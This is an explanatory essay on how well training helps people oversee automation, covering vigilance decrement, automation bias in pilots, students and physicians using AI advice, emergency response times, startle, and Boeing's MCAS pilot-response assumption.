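The study of vigilance began with the failures of trained people. During the Second World War, British aircrew used radar to search for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. *Workload Transition*, a book on how crews cope with sudden changes in their work, recounts that these observers had extensive training and every reason to try hard, yet they missed more signals the longer they watched, and submarines passed beneath them unnoticed.

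The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the "Clock Test" for the Royal Air Force and published it in 1948. A pointer moved round a blank dial in small equal steps, one each second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key. People watched alone for two hours. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, then got only slightly worse. Most of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, therefore happened within the first hour.

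Later researchers distinguish two possible causes. A tired watcher may become worse at telling a double jump from a single one. Or a watcher who has learned that double jumps are rare may want more evidence before reporting one. Wanting more evidence can be reasonable because it reduces false alarms, but it also leads to more misses.

Training can make the second problem worse. Colquhoun and Baddeley found in 1964 that when signals were rare, the performance of people who had practised with frequent signals declined more steeply than that of people who had practised at the realistic rate. A simulator that produces a failure every ten minutes teaches responses efficiently, but it may also teach overseers to expect failures far more often than they occur in real operation. Their detection rate may then fall when failures turn out to be rare.

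Practice can reduce the decline in vigilance over time when it makes detection automatic. In 1981, Fisk and Schneider had people watch for rare targets that either stayed the same or changed between trials. Detection declined little among those who had practised with consistent targets but substantially among those who had to search deliberately. This seems to be because deliberate search takes constant effort and automatic detection does not. Practice therefore helps overseers stay alert for a known signal much more than it helps those told to watch for anything unusual.

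Mackworth largely eliminated the decline by telling watchers immediately whether they had caught or missed each signal. Overseers of real machines cannot normally get this feedback, because anyone who knew about a missed failure would already have dealt with it. Airport screeners do get it for the fictional weapons inserted into their X-ray images, but only for as long as their employer keeps inserting them. Training cannot provide this feedback after the course ends.

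### Recognising what to do

All these experiments used simple signals, but many overseers have to understand a situation, which can take seconds or minutes. Understanding it faster would save far more time than choosing between keys faster.

Some professionals understand situations almost at once. Gary Klein and his colleagues found that officers commanding firefighters usually thought of only one course of action, though the researchers had expected them to compare at least two. The officers recognised the type of fire, imagined carrying out the first plan that came to mind, and went ahead unless they saw a problem. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which Klein wrote with Daniel Kahneman, examines when such judgements deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and the two expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

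They adopt Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition. Something in the situation brings back a pattern from memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. Two conditions follow:

- The environment has to contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could observe and what happens next.
- The person needs a proper chance to learn those cues, through prolonged practice and feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

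Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers identified the cues by going through particular cases with them, and found some that were missing from the medical literature. They then wrote a teaching programme that other units adopted, so new nurses could learn in a course what their colleagues had needed years on the ward to pick up. Stock pickers, by contrast, fail the first condition however long they practise, because any reliable public cue would already have moved the price.

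Rare automation failures differ a good deal on the first condition. A worn pump may vibrate for hours before it stops, and a driver can learn that lane-keeping works poorly at roadworks. The Tesla that failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky gave its driver much less warning. The driver could have seen the truck, but would have had trouble telling that the car had not detected it.

Oversight jobs do badly on the second condition almost by definition. An overseer who meets one failure in three years cannot learn the patterns of failure from experience. The feedback on ordinary days is also misleading. A driver who looks away for ten seconds usually finds that nothing has happened, which is rapid, clear feedback in favour of looking away. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century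 physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid because he was infecting them. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients. Overseeing a very reliable machine seems wicked in a milder way, because the overseer's experience keeps confirming that checking is unnecessary.

Simulators can supply the missing failures and feedback, which is the best argument for spending money on them. But they can meet the second condition only for failures that trainers think of, and long experience of other emergencies may not carry over to the rest. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who faced a skyscraper fire in which the building's heat shielding had been unexpectedly damaged. The firefighters were skilled, but they had never had the opportunity to learn how that building would behave. Even a familiar failure can go differently when it comes without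 warning, as airlines find when they surprise pilots in simulators.

People cannot tell from the inside, even by how confident they feel, whether an intuition comes from skill or from a crude shortcut, so an overseer may act quickly and confidently and still be wrong. Kahneman and Klein also think that expertise is usually uneven across related tasks. An excellent driver can be a beginner at noticing that an automated car is about to make a mistake, because that task depends on different cues.

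Klein's side of the collaboration offers some hope for handling novel failures. Good experts often recognise that a case fits no familiar pattern, and experienced physicians use that feeling as a reason to stop and search for the real diagnosis. An overseer with this ability might sense that something is wrong with a machine without knowing what. Ten minutes could be enough to find the fault and save the plant, but two seconds is too short to begin looking. In that case, the feeling helps only if some response, such as stopping the machine, is safe whatever the fault is.

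### The overall rate of thought

Zheng and Meister estimate that people can turn information into action at about 10 bits per second, across activities as different as typing, video games and memory contests.

In their typist example, an expert types 120 words a minute, which is two words or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. How hard the fingers strike doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. By the same method, a champion who inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in 11.8 bits per second, and a champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18.

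The estimate is relevant to training because these people had already practised for years, so it describes the limit that remains after practice. Zheng and Meister regard many of their numbers as accurate only to within a factor of two, and they list higher rates for some activities. These are 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, though they think the predictability of language inflates the speech figure. Even by the highest of these estimates, no known form of practice brings people anywhere near the speed of a computer.

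Critics have mostly questioned what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit. Sauerbrei's objection matters more for an overseer who has to catch a skid, which relies partly on unconscious bodily control, than for one who has to decide whether a radar track is an airliner.

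Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the task-level rate is low but explains how people do so much with so few bits. A skilled cube solver makes only a few choices a second, such as which learned sequence to run next. The rest depends on trained movements, touch and the mechanics of the cube. On this view, practice makes each choice accomplish more, while the number of choices per second stays roughly the same.

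Practice also reduces the number of possibilities an overseer has to choose between. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely faults takes about 10 bits of information, so an overseer needs at least one second at 10 bits per second, or two at the 5 bits per second of Hick's lamp experiment. If the overseer has learned in training that a flashing light rules out all but four faults, only 2 bits remain, and the minimum falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. Real diagnosis takes longer because the overseer also has to find the evidence, but ruling out faults still shortens it.

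The saving from practice disappears when the situation stops being predictable. Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down drastically when typing random letters, because their speed depends on knowing what usually comes next. A new kind of failure would slow a trained overseer in roughly the same way.

The estimate is an average over seconds or minutes, so it cannot show whether a driver in an emergency will brake in 0.6 seconds or in 1.2. It is more relevant to people who watch many machines or decisions, because they must divide the same few bits among them all. Organisers of StarCraft contests between people and programs offset the difference in speed by limiting the program to a rate of actions that people can sustain.

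In the table below, "movable" means that practice has nearly removed the limit in at least some experiments or occupations, and "fixed" means that no known amount of practice has done so.

| Limit | Effect of practice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among known responses | The cost of extra options can disappear after thousands of trials | Movable |
| Detecting a signal that always means the same thing | Becomes fast and nearly effortless | Movable |
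| Recognising a familiar kind of situation | Becomes almost immediate, given valid cues and prompt feedback | Movable |
| Making two decisions at once | The delay fell from 353 to about 40 milliseconds for two drilled tasks; a new decision probably still blocks the other | Partly movable |
| Watching for rare signals | The decline shrinks for consistent, well-practised signals; ordinary training did not prevent it | Partly movable |
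| Detecting a signal whose meaning changes | Search stays slow and effortful | Mostly fixed |
| Understanding a failure of a new kind | Experts may sense that something is wrong, but still have to work out what | Mostly fixed |
| Overall rate of conscious decisions | Stays around 10 bits per second even in champions, though each decision can achieve more | Fixed |

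## Does training stop people from trusting automation too much?

Practice can speed up a known response, but that doesn't help an overseer who isn't looking when the machine goes wrong. People who rely on a machine often stop checking it, or check only when it alerts them. Training against over-trust tries to change when and how thoroughly they check.

### The negative verdict

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found it in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They wrote that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the overseer's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

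Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues (1998) had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes missed a problem or reported one that did not exist. When it gave a false alert about an engine, every pilot shut the engine down. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots tended to remember confirming cues that had never been there. An airline that uses such accounts to decide what to teach its crews could therefore draw the wrong lesson, and recordings would be safer to use.

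In the same experiment, making pilots answerable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The experiment gives little reason to think that an employer can make overseers feel accountable by telling them they will have to answer for mistakes.

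*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two experiments with students that show more clearly what instructions can do. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. A monitoring aid announced events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. A gauge that entered the red zone stayed there for ten seconds, so students had to look at it within that time to catch a problem the aid had not announced.

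In the first experiment, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Lowering people's opinion of a machine may therefore do little to reduce these errors if they keep waiting for its alerts.

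The second experiment tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. They also told a third group that they must verify, but first explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

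The order to verify, the on-screen prompt and the second crew member made no detectable difference, but the explanation did. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could verify and 3.31 among those told only that they must. The explanation had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the whole experiment. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), reports the same pattern.

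A likely reason for the split is that a wrong instruction gives a student who remembers the briefing a cue to check the gauge. When the aid fails to report an event, there is no cue, so the student has to keep checking the gauges throughout the flight to catch it, and a briefing doesn't make that easier.

Mosier and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with 48 airline pilots, published in 2001, and found that automation bias persisted, with no benefit from either a briefing or prompts to verify. But Skitka points out that the experiment used only two-person crews, so it had no lone pilots to compare them with. The 48 pilots also made up only 24 crews, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

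The briefing cut commission errors by about a third, but even the best-briefed students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The 2010 verdict is therefore right if "prevented" means eliminated, but too strong if it means that training has no effect. The AI Act calls for awareness of automation bias, which in this experiment reduced one of the two kinds of error that the bias causes and did not change the other.

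### Practising with a machine that fails

The best evidence that a different kind of training works comes from an earlier study by Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the review, and two colleagues. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people about failures with letting them experience some.

Their 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. A decision aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check all this against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click on each reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two smaller tasks to keep up with.

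On the first day, all the students practised finding and managing faults by hand. On the second, they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in their training, and the experimenters told these students after each 20-minute unit how many faults they had detected. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

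The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

When the aid missed the tenth fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The groups were tiny (the percentages fit eight of ten students and two of eleven), but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

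At the second missed alarm the gap had almost vanished, with failure rates of 22% and 18%. The warned students had probably learned from the first missed alarm what the others learned in training. If so, failure-exposure training lets overseers have their first surprise in the simulator instead of on the job. That is a large benefit if the first missed alarm at work could destroy the plant, but a smaller one if failures are frequent and do little harm, because people will soon learn the same lesson on the job.

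The training had no effect on commission errors. About 74% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, and they were split almost equally between the two groups.

An earlier experiment from the same Berlin laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, exposed some trainees to the opposite kind of failure, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses. These trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning. But they did not check the system any more often while the aid reported that everything was normal.

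### Why the benefit stays with the failure practised

The two failures require different habits. The operator has to check the readings when nothing seems wrong to catch a missed alarm, but has to compare a few particular readings with the aid's conclusion after an alarm to catch a wrong diagnosis. Someone who has experienced a missed alarm has a good reason to start checking the readings when nothing seems wrong, but no new reason to check the aid's diagnoses.

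People also seem to judge the parts of a machine separately. A driver whose navigation system recommends a closed road, for example, has no reason to doubt the brakes. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, because an operator who distrusted everything after one fault would waste a lot of effort. But they conclude that a course therefore has to include failures of every automated function, which makes training more expensive.

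*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a stronger result for commission errors, from 88 students using a newer version of the same simulation. Half of them saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. For all of them, the aid was then correct for a while before making a wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the students who had seen the earlier error (4.5%) accepted the final one, compared with nine of the others (20.4%).

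This failure came at the start of the working session, not in a separate course, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect of a course would last. The students who experienced the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, and the others looked at 92.0%. Both figures are far above the roughly 60% in the 2008 experiment, where most people accepted the wrong diagnosis. One possible reason is that Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test in diagnosing faults by hand. If so, knowing the underlying system well may protect people as much as any lesson about automation, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

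Reichenbach and colleagues explain the effect of experience with two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis leads the operator to check a little less, while a failure leads the operator to check more and has a much stronger effect than a success. Trust fell sharply after the early wrong diagnosis and recovered only slowly over the correct ones that followed. A warning gives the operator no experience of success or failure, which may be why many students in these experiments stopped checking even though all of them had been warned.

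People can check an automated diagnosis and still miss that it is wrong. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened all of them, but when the experimenters asked what they had seen, four appeared not to have properly taken it in. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and distinguish it from cases where people notice the contradiction and side with the machine anyway. A supervisor who only counted clicks would have concluded that these students had checked properly. Training that rewards checking could even produce more such cases, so it would be better to ask trainees what the readings said.

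The gains may also fade. In a later experiment with a similar design, people trained with an aid that tended either to miss faults or to misdiagnose them, then took a three-hour test a week later. The differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test, which suggests that organisations would have to repeat the exposure to the aid's failures. People who had practised with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. This agrees with the Berlin finding that practice with one kind of failure doesn't protect against another.

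All these experiments tested people within hours or days of training, and the automation failed often. In the 2008 experiment, the trainees who experienced missed alarms saw the aid miss one fault in five during training and one in seven during the test. An overseer of a mature system might wait years for the first failure. These results don't show that a morning of simulator training would still affect how that person checks the system after three years without a failure.

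### Trained doctors, trained pupils and advice from AI

A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025), studied 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps, while those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according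 to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the physicians scored about 23 percentage points lower on those. They had more than 12 minutes per case and could use other sources, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the lower scores. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the age of the model hardly matters.

The trial shows that people can complete a fairly long course and still be misled. The course may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because there was no untrained group. Untrained physicians given the same wrong advice might have scored 73%, or 60%. The trial also had no group working without AI advice, so part of the gap may come from the help that correct advice gave the other physicians.

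In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician may also be misled by a colleague's confident but mistaken note, and nobody would call that automation bias. Testing this would require giving physicians the same errors under different labels, such as a colleague's opinion or a textbook entry. If the label made no difference, a course on the weaknesses of language models would address the wrong problem, and general practice in questioning evidence might help more. The distinction matters less for patients, who get a wrong diagnosis either way.

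Professional experience seems to help more than instruction about AI, but it also has clear limits. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

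| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost the same when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only on correct suggestions would not have learned who could catch an error. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the beginners but still misjudged over half of the images.

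*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) also found that more advanced radiology training protected people, with residents at the higher of two training levels having about a tenth the odds of being swayed in simulated breast-imaging cases. The study included only 20 residents and used written descriptions instead of images. Years of medical training change much more than attitudes to machines, so neither result is much evidence of what a short course could do. A plain warning may do very little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

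*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports one recent trial that randomly assigned final-year secondary pupils either to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The pupils then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They followed 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. It did make pupils ignore more of the correct ones. Similar training could make an overseer's decisions worse by adding needless overrides without catching more errors.

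*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a more active kind of training than reading a text, in which people played the part of a language model going through its own training. Afterwards, the 141 people who did this rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 in the control group. But trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both had heard about AI's limitations. Knowing more about how a model works and trusting it less are evidently separate results, so a test of AI literacy is a poor way to find out whether training has reduced trust.

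Questionnaires that ask people to rate their own skills are a doubtful measure of training. In a trial with middle-school pupils, a brief course in AI literacy improved how they worked through science problems with a language model, and their final scores rose modestly. Their ratings of their own AI skills did not reliably predict how well they worked or what they scored. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports research in which people with higher AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than others did. The research compared existing groups, so it doesn't show that courses cause overconfidence. Still, an organisation should not put much weight on whether its overseers say after a course that they feel ready to catch errors.

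The obvious next step is to give clinicians the kind of practice that worked in Berlin. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends running simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice and having clinicians form their own impression before seeing the AI's. To test the simulations properly, researchers would need one group that practises with wrong advice, one that is only told about it and one that gets neither. They would also need to include correct advice in the test, to see whether the training had made clinicians reject it.

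### When checking less is reasonable

All this assumes that people should check more than they do. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were often too quick to call people complacent. An overseer with several tasks can't look at everything all the time and will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to work out how often the person should have checked and find that they checked less.

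A simple calculation captures the idea. A check is worth making if

p × q × L > c,

where p is the probability that something is wrong, q is the probability that the check catches it in time, L is the loss this would avoid, and c is what the check costs.

In an invented case, an aid misdiagnoses one fault in 1,000, a wrong repair wastes ten hours, and a check takes 30 seconds and catches 90% of errors. Checking saves an average of 32 seconds per fault, so it is barely worthwhile. If the manufacturer improves the aid so that it errs once in 10,000 faults, a 30-second check saves only about three seconds on average, and the operator should stop checking. But if a wrong repair could kill someone, the potential loss is so large that the operator should keep checking even a very reliable aid.

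The objection partly holds for the experiments. In the first study Skitka reports, students with the aid missed more of the unannounced events, but they responded correctly to about 89 of all 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, so relying on the aid helped overall. The mammography readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and could not have known that nearly a third of the rest would be wrong.

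This argument is less convincing as a defence of commission errors. Skitka's students could see the correct reading on the same screen as the wrong instruction, and they knew that the readings were always right. A glance would have taken very little effort, even with a joystick to handle. In the Berlin experiments, the operators had explicit orders to cross-check, so they were not free to decide that checking wasn't worth the effort.

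Given this objection, training should aim to match people's checking to the machine's reliability rather than make them more suspicious. Trainees need to know how often the machine fails and at what, in terms they can use. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends educating users, but notes that a benchmark accuracy of 85% means little to an ordinary person and suggests simpler summaries of expected performance. In exposure training, if the simulator fails on one fault in five and the real machine on one in 5,000, trainees should learn both numbers, or they may make checks that are not worth the effort.

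The speed of the machine also affects whether checking is worthwhile, because it determines q. Suppose that an overseer looks at a system every T seconds, that a failure occurs without an alarm at a random moment, and that the intervention window is W seconds. Once the overseer looks, understanding the problem and acting on it takes another R seconds. The chance of catching the failure is then

(W − R) ÷ T,

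with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

An overseer who has a 60-second window, needs 20 seconds to respond and looks every 80 seconds catches half of all failures. In the 2008 experiment, students who had experienced missed alarms opened about a third more readings per minute than those who had only been warned. If the overseer looked a third more often, every 60 seconds, the catch rate would rise to 67%. The students improved by much more than that, so they presumably also took in more of what they saw. With a 25-second window, the same extra effort raises the catch rate only from 6% to 8%. If the window is 20 seconds or less, even an overseer who never looks away will be too late.

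## Does training help when an emergency leaves only seconds?

In a sudden emergency, an alarm or a lurch usually gets the overseer's attention, so people no longer need persuading to check. They need to respond quickly and correctly. Training could improve the speed of the response or the choice of action, and either gain could last for years or fade within weeks. An experiment that finds one of these effects may show nothing about the others. Cockpits and cars are good places to look for them because researchers can time what people do.

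### How long pilots take

In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) reviewed research on pilots' response times. They found little published data, partly because manufacturers keep their measurements private. The most useful figures come from simulator experiments of the early 1980s. When an alert called for immediate action, pilots took two to three seconds to detect it, five to six seconds to decide what to do and one to two seconds to start doing it. The total was 8 to 11 seconds, and pilots spent more than half of it deciding.

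Thousands of repetitions can make a decision automatic if a signal always means the same thing. If drill achieved that here, responding would take only about three to five seconds. Expecting the alert helps too. In one set of trials, pilots who had a 40-second warning before a collision-avoidance system told them to climb or descend responded in under two seconds.

Pilots need much longer when they have to work out what is happening. In another experiment, a simulated autopilot unexpectedly levelled off during a descent to avoid an unsafe speed. Only 7 of the 16 pilots understood why and corrected the problem, taking 18 seconds on average. US investigators studied whether the airliner that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 could have reached a runway. They allowed 35 seconds for the crew to recognise the bird strike and loss of thrust and decide what to do. Cardosi and colleagues note that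 no cited data supported that figure.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, summarises a 2013 study of this training by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly every time when emergencies took the form they knew from training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in different circumstances.

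The pilots evidently knew the procedures, so more instruction in them would not have helped much. Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills leave out the step of recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. When an instructor announces an engine failure, the pilot practises responding to it but not noticing or understanding it. An airline that tests its crews with the same scripted drills will also overestimate how well they would perform in a real emergency, and will not see how much they differ from one another.

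The Dutch researcher Annemarie Landman reached a similar view after surprising pilots with a simulated stall, in which the wings lose lift. She told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only from predictable scenarios may be "brittle", but that it was still unclear how to train pilots for surprise. She and her colleagues published an experiment on that question later that year.

Twenty airline pilots practised the same kinds of engine and rudder failure in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. Each pilot flew 14 runs, which took about half an hour in total. For ten pilots, the experimenters announced each failure in advance and repeated it in the same form. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. The failures they faced came in mixed order, and the timing, the wind and the affected side varied. They got an explanation after the first run of each pair.

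In the main test, one engine gradually lost more than half its thrust after an apparently normal start to the take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. An aircraft whose engines pull unequally tends to turn and roll towards the weaker one. The pilot can counter this with the control surfaces, but these need fast-moving air to work. A pilot who slows down to land and then adds power can therefore lose control. Landing fast or using little power is safer, and reducing power on the good engine also helps. The practice runs had covered the principles but not this kind of landing.

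| Result in the main test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine when speed reached 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last part of the flight with helpful unequal power | 46% | 18% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Average time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 seconds | 24.1 seconds |

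Varied practice improved how the pilots flew, by more than chance would explain. Three pilots from the predictable group added power as they lost control of the roll, which made matters worse. The differences in how quickly pilots identified the problem could have been due to chance, but only 12 pilots correctly named the rudder failure, so the experiment could have missed a real gain in speed.

Before the main test, the pilots had faced another surprise, unrelated to their practice, when the airspeed indicator began to read too low. Pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Half an hour of varied practice seems to have taught the principles behind one family of failures, but not a general ability to handle surprises.

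During practice, the varied group took longer to identify some failures than the predictable group. An airline that judged the courses by trainees' performance during practice would therefore probably have chosen the worse one. The experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts, because the pilots took the test soon after practising.

*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a 2022 review for the FAA by Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, supports Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies. Aircraft can now be in so many states that nobody can write and rehearse a response to each. As automation improves, the remaining emergencies will become rarer and less alike.

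### Training for startle

Surprise is the mismatch between what someone expects and what happens. Startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to something intense, such as a loud bang. A pilot can be surprised by a wrong airspeed reading without being startled. The pilots in Landman's main test were moderately surprised on average. Those who had trained with varied failures were less surprised. They also reported less startle, but that difference was not statistically significant.

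Startle can use up all of a short intervention window. Wayne Martin, who studies startle at the University of Southern Queensland, told Vector (2017), the magazine of New Zealand's aviation authority, that research indicates pilots can need up to 30 seconds to think clearly after being startled. In his own simulator study, only 5 of 18 pilots responded well.

Some evidence suggests that training can help pilots through the period after a startle when their thinking is impaired. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which Gillen gave crews startle training and tested them in two scenarios, one of them at low altitude. The trained crews did equally well in both. Gillen taught them to manage the startle reaction rather than eliminate it. He recommended that training concentrate on the first 30 seconds and called for research into whether it works over longer intervals.

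In *Startle Effect Management*, Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) asked whether they could develop a technique for reducing the effects of startle and a session to teach it. Any technique that has the pilot pause and regain composure takes time. A ten-second pause at cruising altitude may prevent a bad decision, but a crew that has just taken off may not have that long.

### From the simulator to a real flight

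Cardosi and colleagues advise treating performance in a simulator as the best case. Crews on real flights may be tired, overloaded or used to different company procedures. They are also less likely to expect a failure after hundreds of uneventful flights than in a simulator, even if the simulated failure is unannounced.

The simulator may also be inaccurate, and practising on it could then make a pilot faster at the wrong response. It can reproduce a stall only if engineers know how the aircraft behaves in one, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that manufacturers' data for this were lacking. When US airlines had to introduce full-stall training by March 2019, the FAA let them use simulators without the required modifications only to practise the approach to a stall. FAA guidance on recovering from loss of control also asks airlines to teach instructors the limits of simulation.

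Recordings from real flights avoid these problems, but researchers have rarely used them. Terrence, Gilson and Hancock (2003), in *Assessment of Real Data and Theoretical Issues*, found 14 cockpit voice transcripts from which they could time crews' responses to alarms and urgent remarks. The times ranged from 1 to 41 seconds, with a mean of 9.57 and a standard deviation of 10.56. The mean falls within the 8 to 11 seconds from the simulators, but the spread is very wide. The sample is also small, and cockpit recordings mostly become public after something has gone badly wrong.

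A much larger effort is under way at MITRE, which runs a research centre for the FAA. McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* describes how its researchers searched data from 30 million flights and selected 16,000 records to study stalls and cases where aircraft came too close together. They timed each step of the crews' responses and compared the total with the time available. Like the nuclear regulator's method, their models estimate how often people fail because they run out of time, make a mistake, or both. If airlines linked such records to crews' training histories, they could check whether a course that works in the simulator also changes how crews respond in flight.

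### The four-second assumption behind the Boeing 737 MAX

Long before an aircraft carries passengers, its manufacturer has to make assumptions about how pilots will respond. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS would act again five seconds later. A single faulty sensor could set it off.

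In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing expected pilots to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and immediately counter it. If it continued, Boeing assumed they would treat it as a "runaway stabilizer" and follow a memorised procedure, which includes setting two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor. Boeing therefore classed the failure as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", with less strict safety requirements.

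The FAA guidance that the NTSB quotes called for "immediate action" without giving a number of seconds, but HeraldNet reports that Boeing followed an FAA guideline in assuming a response within four seconds. Four seconds is half the lower figure from the 1980s simulator experiments, and Boeing had its own evidence that it could be too short. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, a congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic", but Boeing employees did not tell the FAA.

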